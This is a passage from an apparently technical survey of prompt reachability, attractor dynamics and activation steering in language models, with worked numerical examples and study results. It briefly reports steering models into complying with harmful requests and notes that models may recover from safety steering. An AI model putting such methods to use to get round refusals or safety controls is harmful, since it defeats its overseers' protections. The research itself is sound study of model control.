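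To see what real models can reach, Bhargava and colleagues used automated search to look for prompts of up to ten tokens for Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The fixed texts in the main test were 8 to 32 tokens long. The results for Falcon-7b were:

| Target | Reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% |
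| A token drawn from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% |

Across all three models, the first figure was at least 97 per cent and the second at least 85 per cent. The true figures could be higher, because the search may have missed prompts that work. Among the randomly drawn tokens that the search did reach, the necessary prompt length was almost unrelated to how likely the token was originally. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, so a low probability in normal use doesn't guarantee that a token is out of reach.

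### From one token to a whole text

These success rates don't necessarily hold for longer outputs. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so there are about 65,000 times as many possible eleven-token continuations as prompts of up to ten tokens. Under greedy decoding, each prompt gives only one continuation, so at most about one in 65,000 of these continuations is reachable, however good the search. Most possible continuations are gibberish, but a prompt that produces the first token of a useful text may still not produce the rest.

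The search also allowed meaningless prompts, and the test ended after one token, so it couldn't show whether coherent text would follow. Even when a longer text starts as intended, an inserted passage can lose its effect once it leaves the context.

Knowing that a suitable input exists is also different from having it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the layers of most modern transformers can produce any output vectors if someone can choose the input vectors freely. A block in such a layer turns x into x + f(N(x)), where N is normalisation. To produce a target y, we need an x that satisfies

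x = y − f(N(x))

An input x gives a residual block x + f(N(x)) the output y if x = y − f(N(x)). Normalisation keeps N(x) bounded, so the length of f(N(x)) is bounded too. The right-hand side therefore maps any large enough ball into itself and, because it is continuous, Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point, which is the input we need. If every block can produce any output, a stack of blocks can too.

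Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model. The sentence came from the choice of vectors, so it isn't evidence of what GPT-2 had learned. Ordinary users can choose only tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to prompts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the input with a practical amount of computation. Trying every ten-token prompt for Falcon would take more than 10⁴⁸ runs.

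### Estimating controllable sets from samples

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs no access to a model's internals. The user chooses a measurable property, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and a way to generate requests at random. The toolkit runs many dialogues and records which values the property takes.

To decide how many dialogues are enough, the researcher divides the scale into N intervals. If the requests produce an interval with probability at least p, the chance that m independent dialogues all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such interval is at most N times this. Keeping it below δ requires

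m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and the theorem also requires m to be at least N. With ten intervals and p = δ = 0.05, 104 dialogues are enough. The calculation makes no assumptions about how the model works.

This gives the reachable set for one starting text. To estimate which values are controllable, meaning reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting texts, the toolkit repeats the process from many starting texts and keeps only the values reached from all of them. The number of starting texts must be at least ln(εδ′)/ln(1 − α), where ε limits how much the estimate wrongly includes and δ′ is the risk of exceeding that limit. For α = 0.1 and ε = δ′ = 0.05, the minimum is 57.

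The chance of error also accumulates across the 57 reachable sets. With 95 per cent confidence in each set, the confidence that all of them are correct would be only about 5 per cent. Raising the confidence in each to 99.9 per cent takes 180 dialogues per starting text, or about 10,000 in total, and gives an overall confidence of about 90 per cent.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen requests, starting texts and measuring tool. The toolkit would leave out a value that ordinary requests almost never produce, even if a carefully optimised prompt could reach it. Bhargava and colleagues looked for any prompt that works, whereas Cheng and colleagues estimate what typical requests achieve, which is more useful for most users.

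A value can be in the controllable set even if the model's outputs don't depend on the request. A model whose formality varied at random would eventually produce every value from every starting text. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report how closely outputs match requests. Two image generators in their tests could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1.

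### How well models hit simple targets

Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The dialogues had five turns, and after each turn the user's message reported how far the output was from the target. The table shows how much of each range was controllable when the first request contained five examples:

| Target | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
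| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not all | All | All |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | Not all | All | Not all |

Gemma3-4B also did best at writing strings of one to ten characters, but it covered only 80 per cent of that range. Without examples, no model covered the full range of formality. Success on one task did not predict success on another. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as asked, but it failed on too many starting texts to count as controllable.

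The examples may have made the formality task easier than it looks. In three dialogues that Cheng and colleagues inspected, Qwen3-4B generally picked the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words. This strategy might not work for a long report on a new subject. When asked for an average word length, the model often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

The feedback often made the models overshoot, even though it included both the requested and the measured formality. Cheng and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the models may have overcorrected. For example, if the target is 0.5, the first output is 0.8, and each correction is 1.8 times the error, the next three outputs are 0.26, 0.69 and 0.35. Each turn multiplies the error by −0.8, so the target is a stable fixed point, but five turns aren't enough to get close to it. If each correction is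 more than twice the error, the target becomes unstable and the error grows.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models had a wider controllable range of formality. But without examples, even the largest model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values chosen at random.

Longer texts are harder to control. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models and found that most followed requests for short texts reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length. Almost none could produce texts as long as their developers claimed. Reasoning models did best, ahead of models designed for long texts.

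Moving one property of a text to its target can also change another property, as in the two-coordinate system. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model trained to follow style requests was asked to make a text less formal. It did so partly by adding filler phrases, which lengthened the sentences and raised the estimated reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6. A user who wants informal text that is easy to read needs to check both formality and reading level.

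### Why strong attractors resist control

Attractors affect how far a limited input can move a system. Suppose the one-unit network's state becomes tanh(wh + u) at each step, and an operator can choose any input u between −1 and 1. The weight w determines how strongly the network holds its state:

| Weight w | Attractors without input | Effect of the operator's input | After the input stops |
|---|---|---|---|
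| 0.5 | 0 | Moves the state up to about 0.9 from zero | The state returns to 0 |
| 2 | 0.957 and −0.957 | Can switch the state from one to the other | The state stays switched |
| 4 | 0.999 and −0.999 | Too weak to switch the state | The state returns to where it was |

With w = 2, a constant input below −0.53 removes the positive attractor, and an input of −1 moves the state past zero in three steps. With w = 4, removing the attractor requires an input below −2.15, which is outside the operator's range. With w = 0.5, the operator can move the state easily but must keep applying the input to hold it there.

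If a language model had a deep basin around polite conversation, it would recover from a hostile message, but it would also tend to stay polite when a user wanted a blunt answer. A deep basin around a bad habit would make corrections fade. A deep basin would make the model harder to control, though still controllable if inputs were unlimited. Real prompts have a limited length, so a basin can put some outputs out of reach in practice.

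The conflict is less severe when wanted and unwanted pushes have different directions. In the sentiment network, for example, the effects of pushes along the line attractor lasted much longer than those of sideways pushes. A chatbot would need a similar way to distinguish a user's correction from a hostile instruction in a document, since both arrive as tokens.

Soatto and colleagues suggest adding a control input, chosen by the chatbot or its designer, to steer the conversation away before it reaches an undesirable state. Such a controller could leave ordinary requests almost untouched and intervene only near the boundary, which a deep basin can't do. It would have to detect the boundary early enough, and its input would have to be strong enough to overcome the user's.

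## Steering hidden states with attractor targets and feedback

Most researchers who use activation steering add a fixed vector to a model's hidden states. Others choose a target for the state to approach, or measure the state at each step and correct it only as much as needed.

### Adding a vector or pulling towards a target

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as rude and polite ones, and averages the hidden states of each set at one layer. The vector r is the polite average minus the rude one. While the model generates text, the researcher changes the hidden state x to x + αr, where α is the chosen strength.

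Suppose the rude states average 2 along this direction and the polite ones 6, so r is 4. With α = 1, steering adds 4 to every state. A typical rude state moves from 2 to 6, but a state already at the polite average of 6 moves to 10.

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh describe a pull that weakens as the state approaches a target y:

dx/dt = f(x) + λ(y − x)

Here f is the change the state would undergo by itself, and λ is the strength of the pull.

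A one-dimensional example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose each step multiplies the state x by 0.8, so it decays toward 0 without steering. The target is 10. Plain steering adds a constant c at every step, while the pull adds λ(10 − x). Both start from 0.

| Intervention | First four states | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, c = 2 | 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 | 10 |
| Constant, c = 4 | 4, 7.2, 9.8, 11.8 | 20 |
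| Pull, λ = 0.4 | 4, 5.6, 6.2, 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Pull, λ = 1.5 | 15, 4.5, 11.9, 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Pull, λ = 2 | 20, −4, 24.8, −9.8 | Never |

At high strength, plain steering pushes the state past the target and keeps it there. With the pull, the state jumps back and forth across its resting point when λ is above 0.8, and the jumps grow when λ is above 1.8. When the pull is weak, the state stops short of the target because its tendency to return to 0 balances the pull.

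Adding a constant of 2 brings the state exactly to the target of 10, but choosing that constant requires knowing the dynamics. If the text also adds 1 to the state at every step, plain steering settles at 15 instead of 10. The pull with λ = 0.4 is less affected, settling at 8.3 instead of 6.7.

In a real model, pulling on the whole vector also shrinks the differences between the states of different texts. The new state is (1 − λ)x + λy, so λ = 0.5 halves these differences. Pulling only along the direction of interest avoids this.

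In this example, the state moves back towards 0 once the steering stops, whichever method is used, and after ten steps only 11 per cent of the displacement remains.

### The argument for attractor-based control

In the one-unit network, by contrast, a single push across zero changes the state permanently. For this idea to be useful in language models, the desired behaviour has to correspond to an attractor, researchers must be able to estimate where that attractor is, and a push into its basin must still have an effect after the push ends. The method also has to work better than prompting, fine-tuning or adding a vector.

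The evidence that behaviours correspond to attractors is weak. Chytas and Singh found that prompts on one subject have similar hidden states, but they did not displace a state to see whether it would return. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, also concludes that existing results make attractor regimes plausible but do not establish them. One of those results is that attention is mathematically equivalent to an update of a modern Hopfield network, but Kelly notes that this covers only the computation within a single pass, not the generation of a whole text.

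Kelly proposes dividing the difficulty of pushing a model out of a behaviour by the difficulty of pushing it in. A ratio above 1 would mean the behaviour is harder to leave than to enter. But the ratio can't be used to determine whether attractors exist. In the one-unit network, the positive and negative states are both attractors, yet the ratio is 1 because leaving the positive state takes a push of just over 0.957 and entering it from the negative state takes a push of the same size.

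Estimating a location is easier, because any set of hidden states has an average. But that average may not suit other kinds of text, and several of the controllers below have this problem.

### What remains when the steering stops

After steering stops, the tokens written during it stay in the context, along with the stored attention data for those positions, which later tokens read. Either could prolong the effect even without a basin of attraction. Three studies have removed the steering and examined what remained.

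*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers only at the start of generation. It reports that the effect can last well beyond the steered steps and can change how a model formats its final answer after long reasoning. The paper does not establish whether the effect persists through a lasting internal state or through the text already generated.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) looks for persistence across layers instead of tokens. It adds a vector at one layer and subtracts the same vector at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between have computed. If those layers had turned the added vector into a self-sustaining change, the effect should survive the subtraction. The paper tested seven steering directions in each of two models, one Qwen and one Llama. In all 14 cases, the intended effect survived only when the subtraction came late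 in the network, at layer 22 or later in Qwen and layer 18 or later in Llama.

This is good evidence that the effect depends on the added vector through most of the network. It doesn't rule out basins of attraction, because subtracting the vector also pushes the state in the opposite direction. In the one-unit network, subtracting 1 moves the state from 0.957 to the negative attractor, and adding 1 later moves it back across zero.

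The third study tested whether steered text alone keeps a model off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant subjects, then gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters of its answers to the same model without steering. The model recomputed all its hidden states, so only the text could carry over the effect of steering. It explicitly restarted its answer in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. The other runs may have stayed off topic or returned to the question without comment; the study did not count how many did each.

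Researchers could separate the two kinds of trace by stopping the steering partway through an answer and continuing it twice, once with the stored attention data from the steered steps and once with that data recomputed from the text. If both continuations behaved alike, the effect would be coming from the text. To test for a basin, they would also have to continue until the steered text had left the context.

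### Applications of concept attractors

Chytas and Singh applied their averages to several practical tasks, including unlearning, in which a model must stop revealing certain information but keep its other abilities. They used the TOFU benchmark, which contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. For every author to be forgotten, they stored the average hidden state at layer 24. When the cosine similarity between a new answer's hidden state and a stored average was high enough, the program replaced the answer with a fixed refusal.

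The table shows results for the hardest version, in which the model has to forget 10 per cent of the authors. Utility measures how well the model answers other questions. The leakage score measures how much of the correct answer still appears in the model's reply, so lower is better.

| Method | Utility | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 62.67 | 97.67 |
| Preference optimisation | 53.95 | 6.02 |
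| Negative preference optimisation | 17.01 | 20.10 |
| ECO | 62.35 | 6.94 |
| Stored averages | 61.34 | 19.54 |

ECO, which uses trained classifiers to detect forbidden subjects and then adds noise to the prompt, did better on both measures. But when the model had to forget only 1 per cent of the authors, the stored averages did better, with a leakage score of 0.48 compared with 3.32 for ECO. The stored averages also require no training and no examples of what the model should remember.

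This method detects and blocks answers rather than steering the model. It also doesn't depend on attractor theory, because comparing a new item with the average of each class is a standard way to classify and works whenever the classes are far enough apart.

Chytas and Singh also steer the model in other tasks, but without using the pull in their equation. To make text less toxic, they averaged the hidden states of toxic sentences at layer 16 and subtracted this average from the state at every token. This is ordinary vector steering without a contrasting set of non-toxic sentences. The push stays the same however far the state moves from the toxic average. Because they applied it at every token, the experiment can't show whether the change would last after the push stopped.

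Their comparison on Llama2-7B includes both prompting and fine-tuning:

| Method | Toxicity | Overlap with reference text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.60 | 73.15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 66.81 | 74.19 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 49.94 | 57.32 |
| In-context vectors | 39.54 | 65.97 |
| Subtracting the toxic average | 37.66 | 61.27 |

In-context vectors, an existing steering method, use pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. Subtracting the average lowered toxicity by about two points more than in-context vectors did but reduced the overlap by almost five points, so neither method is clearly better. Both reduced toxicity far more than putting examples in the prompt did, although a newer model might respond better to them.

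In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a program in one language and steered it towards the average state for a second language. The model translated the program without being asked to. Another language model, o4, scored the translations higher than those from several other steering and classifier methods. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of asking the model to translate the program. The programs solve exercises with known answers, so running the translations would be a more reliable check than a model's judgement.

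### Linear control with a guarantee

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish between steering, which pushes a state in a promising direction, and control, which guarantees that it ends up in a specified region. Their method first trains a linear probe at each layer to estimate a property of the text, such as the probability that it is toxic. The user sets the highest score b that w·x may have, where w is the vector of the probe's weights. If the score is above b, the method changes the state by

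θ = (b − w·x) w / ‖w‖²

If the score is already low enough, it does nothing. This is the smallest change that brings the score down to b.

For example, take a probe with w = (3, 4) and a state with a score of 2, which corresponds to a toxicity probability of 88 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent corresponds to a score of −2.94. The method adds (−0.59, −0.79) to the state, a change of length 0.99, which is just enough to lower the score to −2.94. A state with a score of −3.5 is already within the limit, so the method leaves it unchanged.

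This is feedback control, and it doesn't need an attractor, because the user defines the permitted region and the controller puts the state there at each chosen layer and token.

The guarantee covers the probe's score but not the text. It would cover the text only if the probe were correct for every state the model could reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge is rarely true. In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the scores always ended in the permitted range. Stricter limits produced fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the strictest did not eliminate them. The method worked much better for controlling the output language, and could make the model write Spanish after an English prompt almost every time.

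Cheng and Amo Alonso compared their controller with two steering methods and a prompt. They report that it matched the better steering method at reducing negative text, outperformed the other two baselines, and kept the text natural. But they gave the prompt to instruction-tuned versions of the models, so the comparison with prompting changed both the model and the method.

How well the probes worked on new kinds of text depended on the model. The table shows the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that the continuation was in Spanish:

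| English prompts | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese instead. The controller was also less effective when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend using it to prevent problems rather than correct them. Text already in the context probably limits the effect of changing the newest state, much as repeated text limited the temperature controllers for repetition loops.

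### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

Engineers often use controllers with three terms. The proportional term responds to the present error, like the pull in the one-dimensional example. The integral term responds to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing.

The integral term corrects a pull that leaves the state short of its target. With λ = 0.4, the state in the example settles at 6.7 instead of 10. Adding 0.2 times the sum of all errors so far moves it through 6.0, 9.2, 10.6, 11.1, 11.0 and 10.8 towards 10. The state can settle only at 10, because the sum keeps changing until the error is zero. A derivative term can reduce the overshoot to 11.1.

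Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this to the layers of a transformer. Their steering vector at layer k is

u(k) = K₁r(k) + K₂[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K₃[r(k) − r(k−1)]

where r(k) is the difference between the two average states at that layer. Ordinary steering uses only the first term. They prove that it leaves an error when something keeps disturbing the state, and that under certain conditions the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. These results describe where the error settles after many steps, so they say less about a model with a few dozen different layers.

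The main test measured how often two models continued a prompt with toxic text, as judged by a language model:

| Steering | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Difference of averages | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Same, recalculated after steering earlier layers | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Same, with all three terms | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Recalculating the averages accounts for more of the improvement than the additional terms do. The ranges reported for the last two methods also overlap in both models. In another test, which steered models to comply with harmful requests, the three-term controller succeeded 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points more often than the difference of averages in all five models of the main comparison. Neither comparison included prompting.

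During use, Nguyen and colleagues' design is open-loop control with carefully chosen vectors, although they call it closed-loop. They compute r(k) from averages over training texts, and the resulting vectors they add to a model's states are the same for every prompt, however far its state is from the target.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses feedback to steer models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. At each step while the model runs, the controller measures how far a property of the behaviour is from its target. It combines the proportional, integral and derivative terms of this error into one number, which it uses to scale the activity of selected neurons. The derivative term is useful because sudden changes in scaling can make the robot's movements oscillate.

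### Differential equations and barriers

Other methods recalculate the direction of the push as the state moves. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), a survey, describes one called ODESteer. ODESteer treats vector addition as one large step of Euler's method and replaces it with several smaller steps. A barrier function, which control engineers use to mark the edge of a safe region, sets the direction of each step. Here the function is the logarithm of how common the current state is among desired texts relative to undesired ones.

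In a one-dimensional example, the desired states form a bell curve around 1, the undesired states form one around −1, and each step follows the slope of this function. If both curves are equally wide, the slope is the same everywhere, and the small steps add up to plain vector steering. If the desired curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the undesired curve has one of 2, the slope is 1.25 − 0.75x. The steps then come to rest at about 1.67, as they would under a pull towards a target. If the standard deviations are swapped, the slope is 1.25 + 0.75x, so the push keeps growing from the centre of either group. Whether the method creates a resting point therefore depends on how the training states are distributed.

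*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned barriers for safety. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates each layer by a linear map, so one can plan pushes across several layers with standard methods. Unlike plain steering, this approach uses knowledge of the dynamics, and it requires no attractor. As with other linear approximations, the plan is reliable only if the pushes are small enough.

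Feedback can also act on token scores instead of hidden states. *Semantic Lenia* (Kayama, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how similar the final hidden state is to the average vector of some chosen words, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a centre of 0.5 and a width setting of 0.05, the method raises the scores of related tokens when the similarity is between 0.44 and 0.56, and lowers them when it is higher. If raising the scores also raises the similarity, the similarity should hover around 0.56, and the text should stay related to the subject without merely repeating its words. Below 0.44 the method does nothing, so it doesn't steer back a text that has drifted too far.

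### Holding a model near its assistant persona

Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can drift into other characters during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the residual stream associated with the assistant persona and sets a lower limit τ on the state's projection onto it. If τ is 2, a projection of 0.5 becomes 2, while a projection of 3 stays the same. The rest of the state does not change. The researchers had to apply this "activation capping" at several layers at once to see useful effects.

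The threshold τ is the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses in which models answered either as the assistant or as other characters. This value is also close to the assistant's average projection. If the assistant's own responses are spread evenly around that average, the limit would raise the projections of about half of them, most only slightly, so it would affect ordinary answers as well as unusual drift.

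Capping could stabilise a persona even if the persona is not an attractor, because the limit itself restricts the state for as long as researchers apply it. If the persona were an attractor, the state would also return after a moderate push with the limit switched off.

The right limit also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares other languages' default states with limits calculated from English and finds that the limits do not transfer. If a language's default state lies below the English limit, capping would shift the model's activations even when it is already behaving as the assistant.

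### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the most important baseline for all these methods because it needs no access to a model's internal states. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting with activation steering across many kinds of behaviour. Steering matched or exceeded prompting for personality traits and for deliberately misaligned behaviour, but it was much worse at imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steered texts were more often repetitive or disconnected.

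The difference between personality and knowledge makes sense because adding the same vector at every token can raise or lower a general tendency, but it can't supply the different facts that each sentence about a particular person requires. A prompt can name the person and let the model retrieve those facts.

The same study concludes that steering is ineffective for precise formatting, but *One Token Can Be Enough* reports that brief steering can control the format of an answer. The duration of steering might explain the difference, because steering that ends early leaves the rest of the text undisturbed. Testing brief steering on the first study's tasks would show whether it also avoids the loss of coherence.

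Steering also has side effects because hidden states encode many properties at once. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) chooses the change that disturbs other properties least, penalizing changes more in directions where activations are usually large. Suppose the aim is to raise the sum of two coordinates by 1. The smallest change raises each by 0.5. If the first coordinate has nine times the weight of the second, raising the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.9 is better, because it lowers the weighted sum of squared changes from 2.5 to 0.9. The researchers report less damage to unrelated tasks. The same weighting could replace the smallest-change rule in Cheng and Amo Alonso's controller.

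### When a model recovers from steering

Models sometimes return to the original question while the steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain 38 subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break hidden states into many components, often matching recognisable topics. They adjusted the steering strength until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

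In one answer about probability, Llama-3.3-70B began by describing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 per cent of its answers and improved in 3.8 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma-2 models each improved in less than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. These figures exclude silent recoveries, and five models from two families are too few to show whether size explains the difference.

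Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering gave the model little to correct, and strong steering made its text incoherent. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its rate of restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent.

Error correction explains the model's restarts and return to the topic better than the idea that the topic is an attractor. The original question stays in the context, so the model can compare what it has written with what the user asked. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, less often than the unsteered model that received the same off-topic text. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering mainly hinders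 correction.

The model's internal states also contribute to recovery. Setting 26 autoencoder components associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent of answers, while removing random components did not. This shows that the components help produce restarts, but not that they form a dedicated error detector.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart. In 447 recoveries, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no passage it scored 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement.

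This estimate may be too low. The study counts a recovery only if the later attempt scores higher than the first, so the 447 corrections were selected for success, while the comparison texts were not. To remove this advantage, the researchers could keep only the first sentence of each correction and generate several new steered continuations from it. If the new continuations scored close to 30, selection would explain most of the difference.

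Recovery could protect a model against tampering with its activations, but it could also undo steering that a developer uses for safety. McKenzie and colleagues tested only steering towards irrelevant topics, so it isn't known how often models recover from steering towards honesty or away from harmful content. A steered answer that stays on the user's subject would be less likely to make the model start again.
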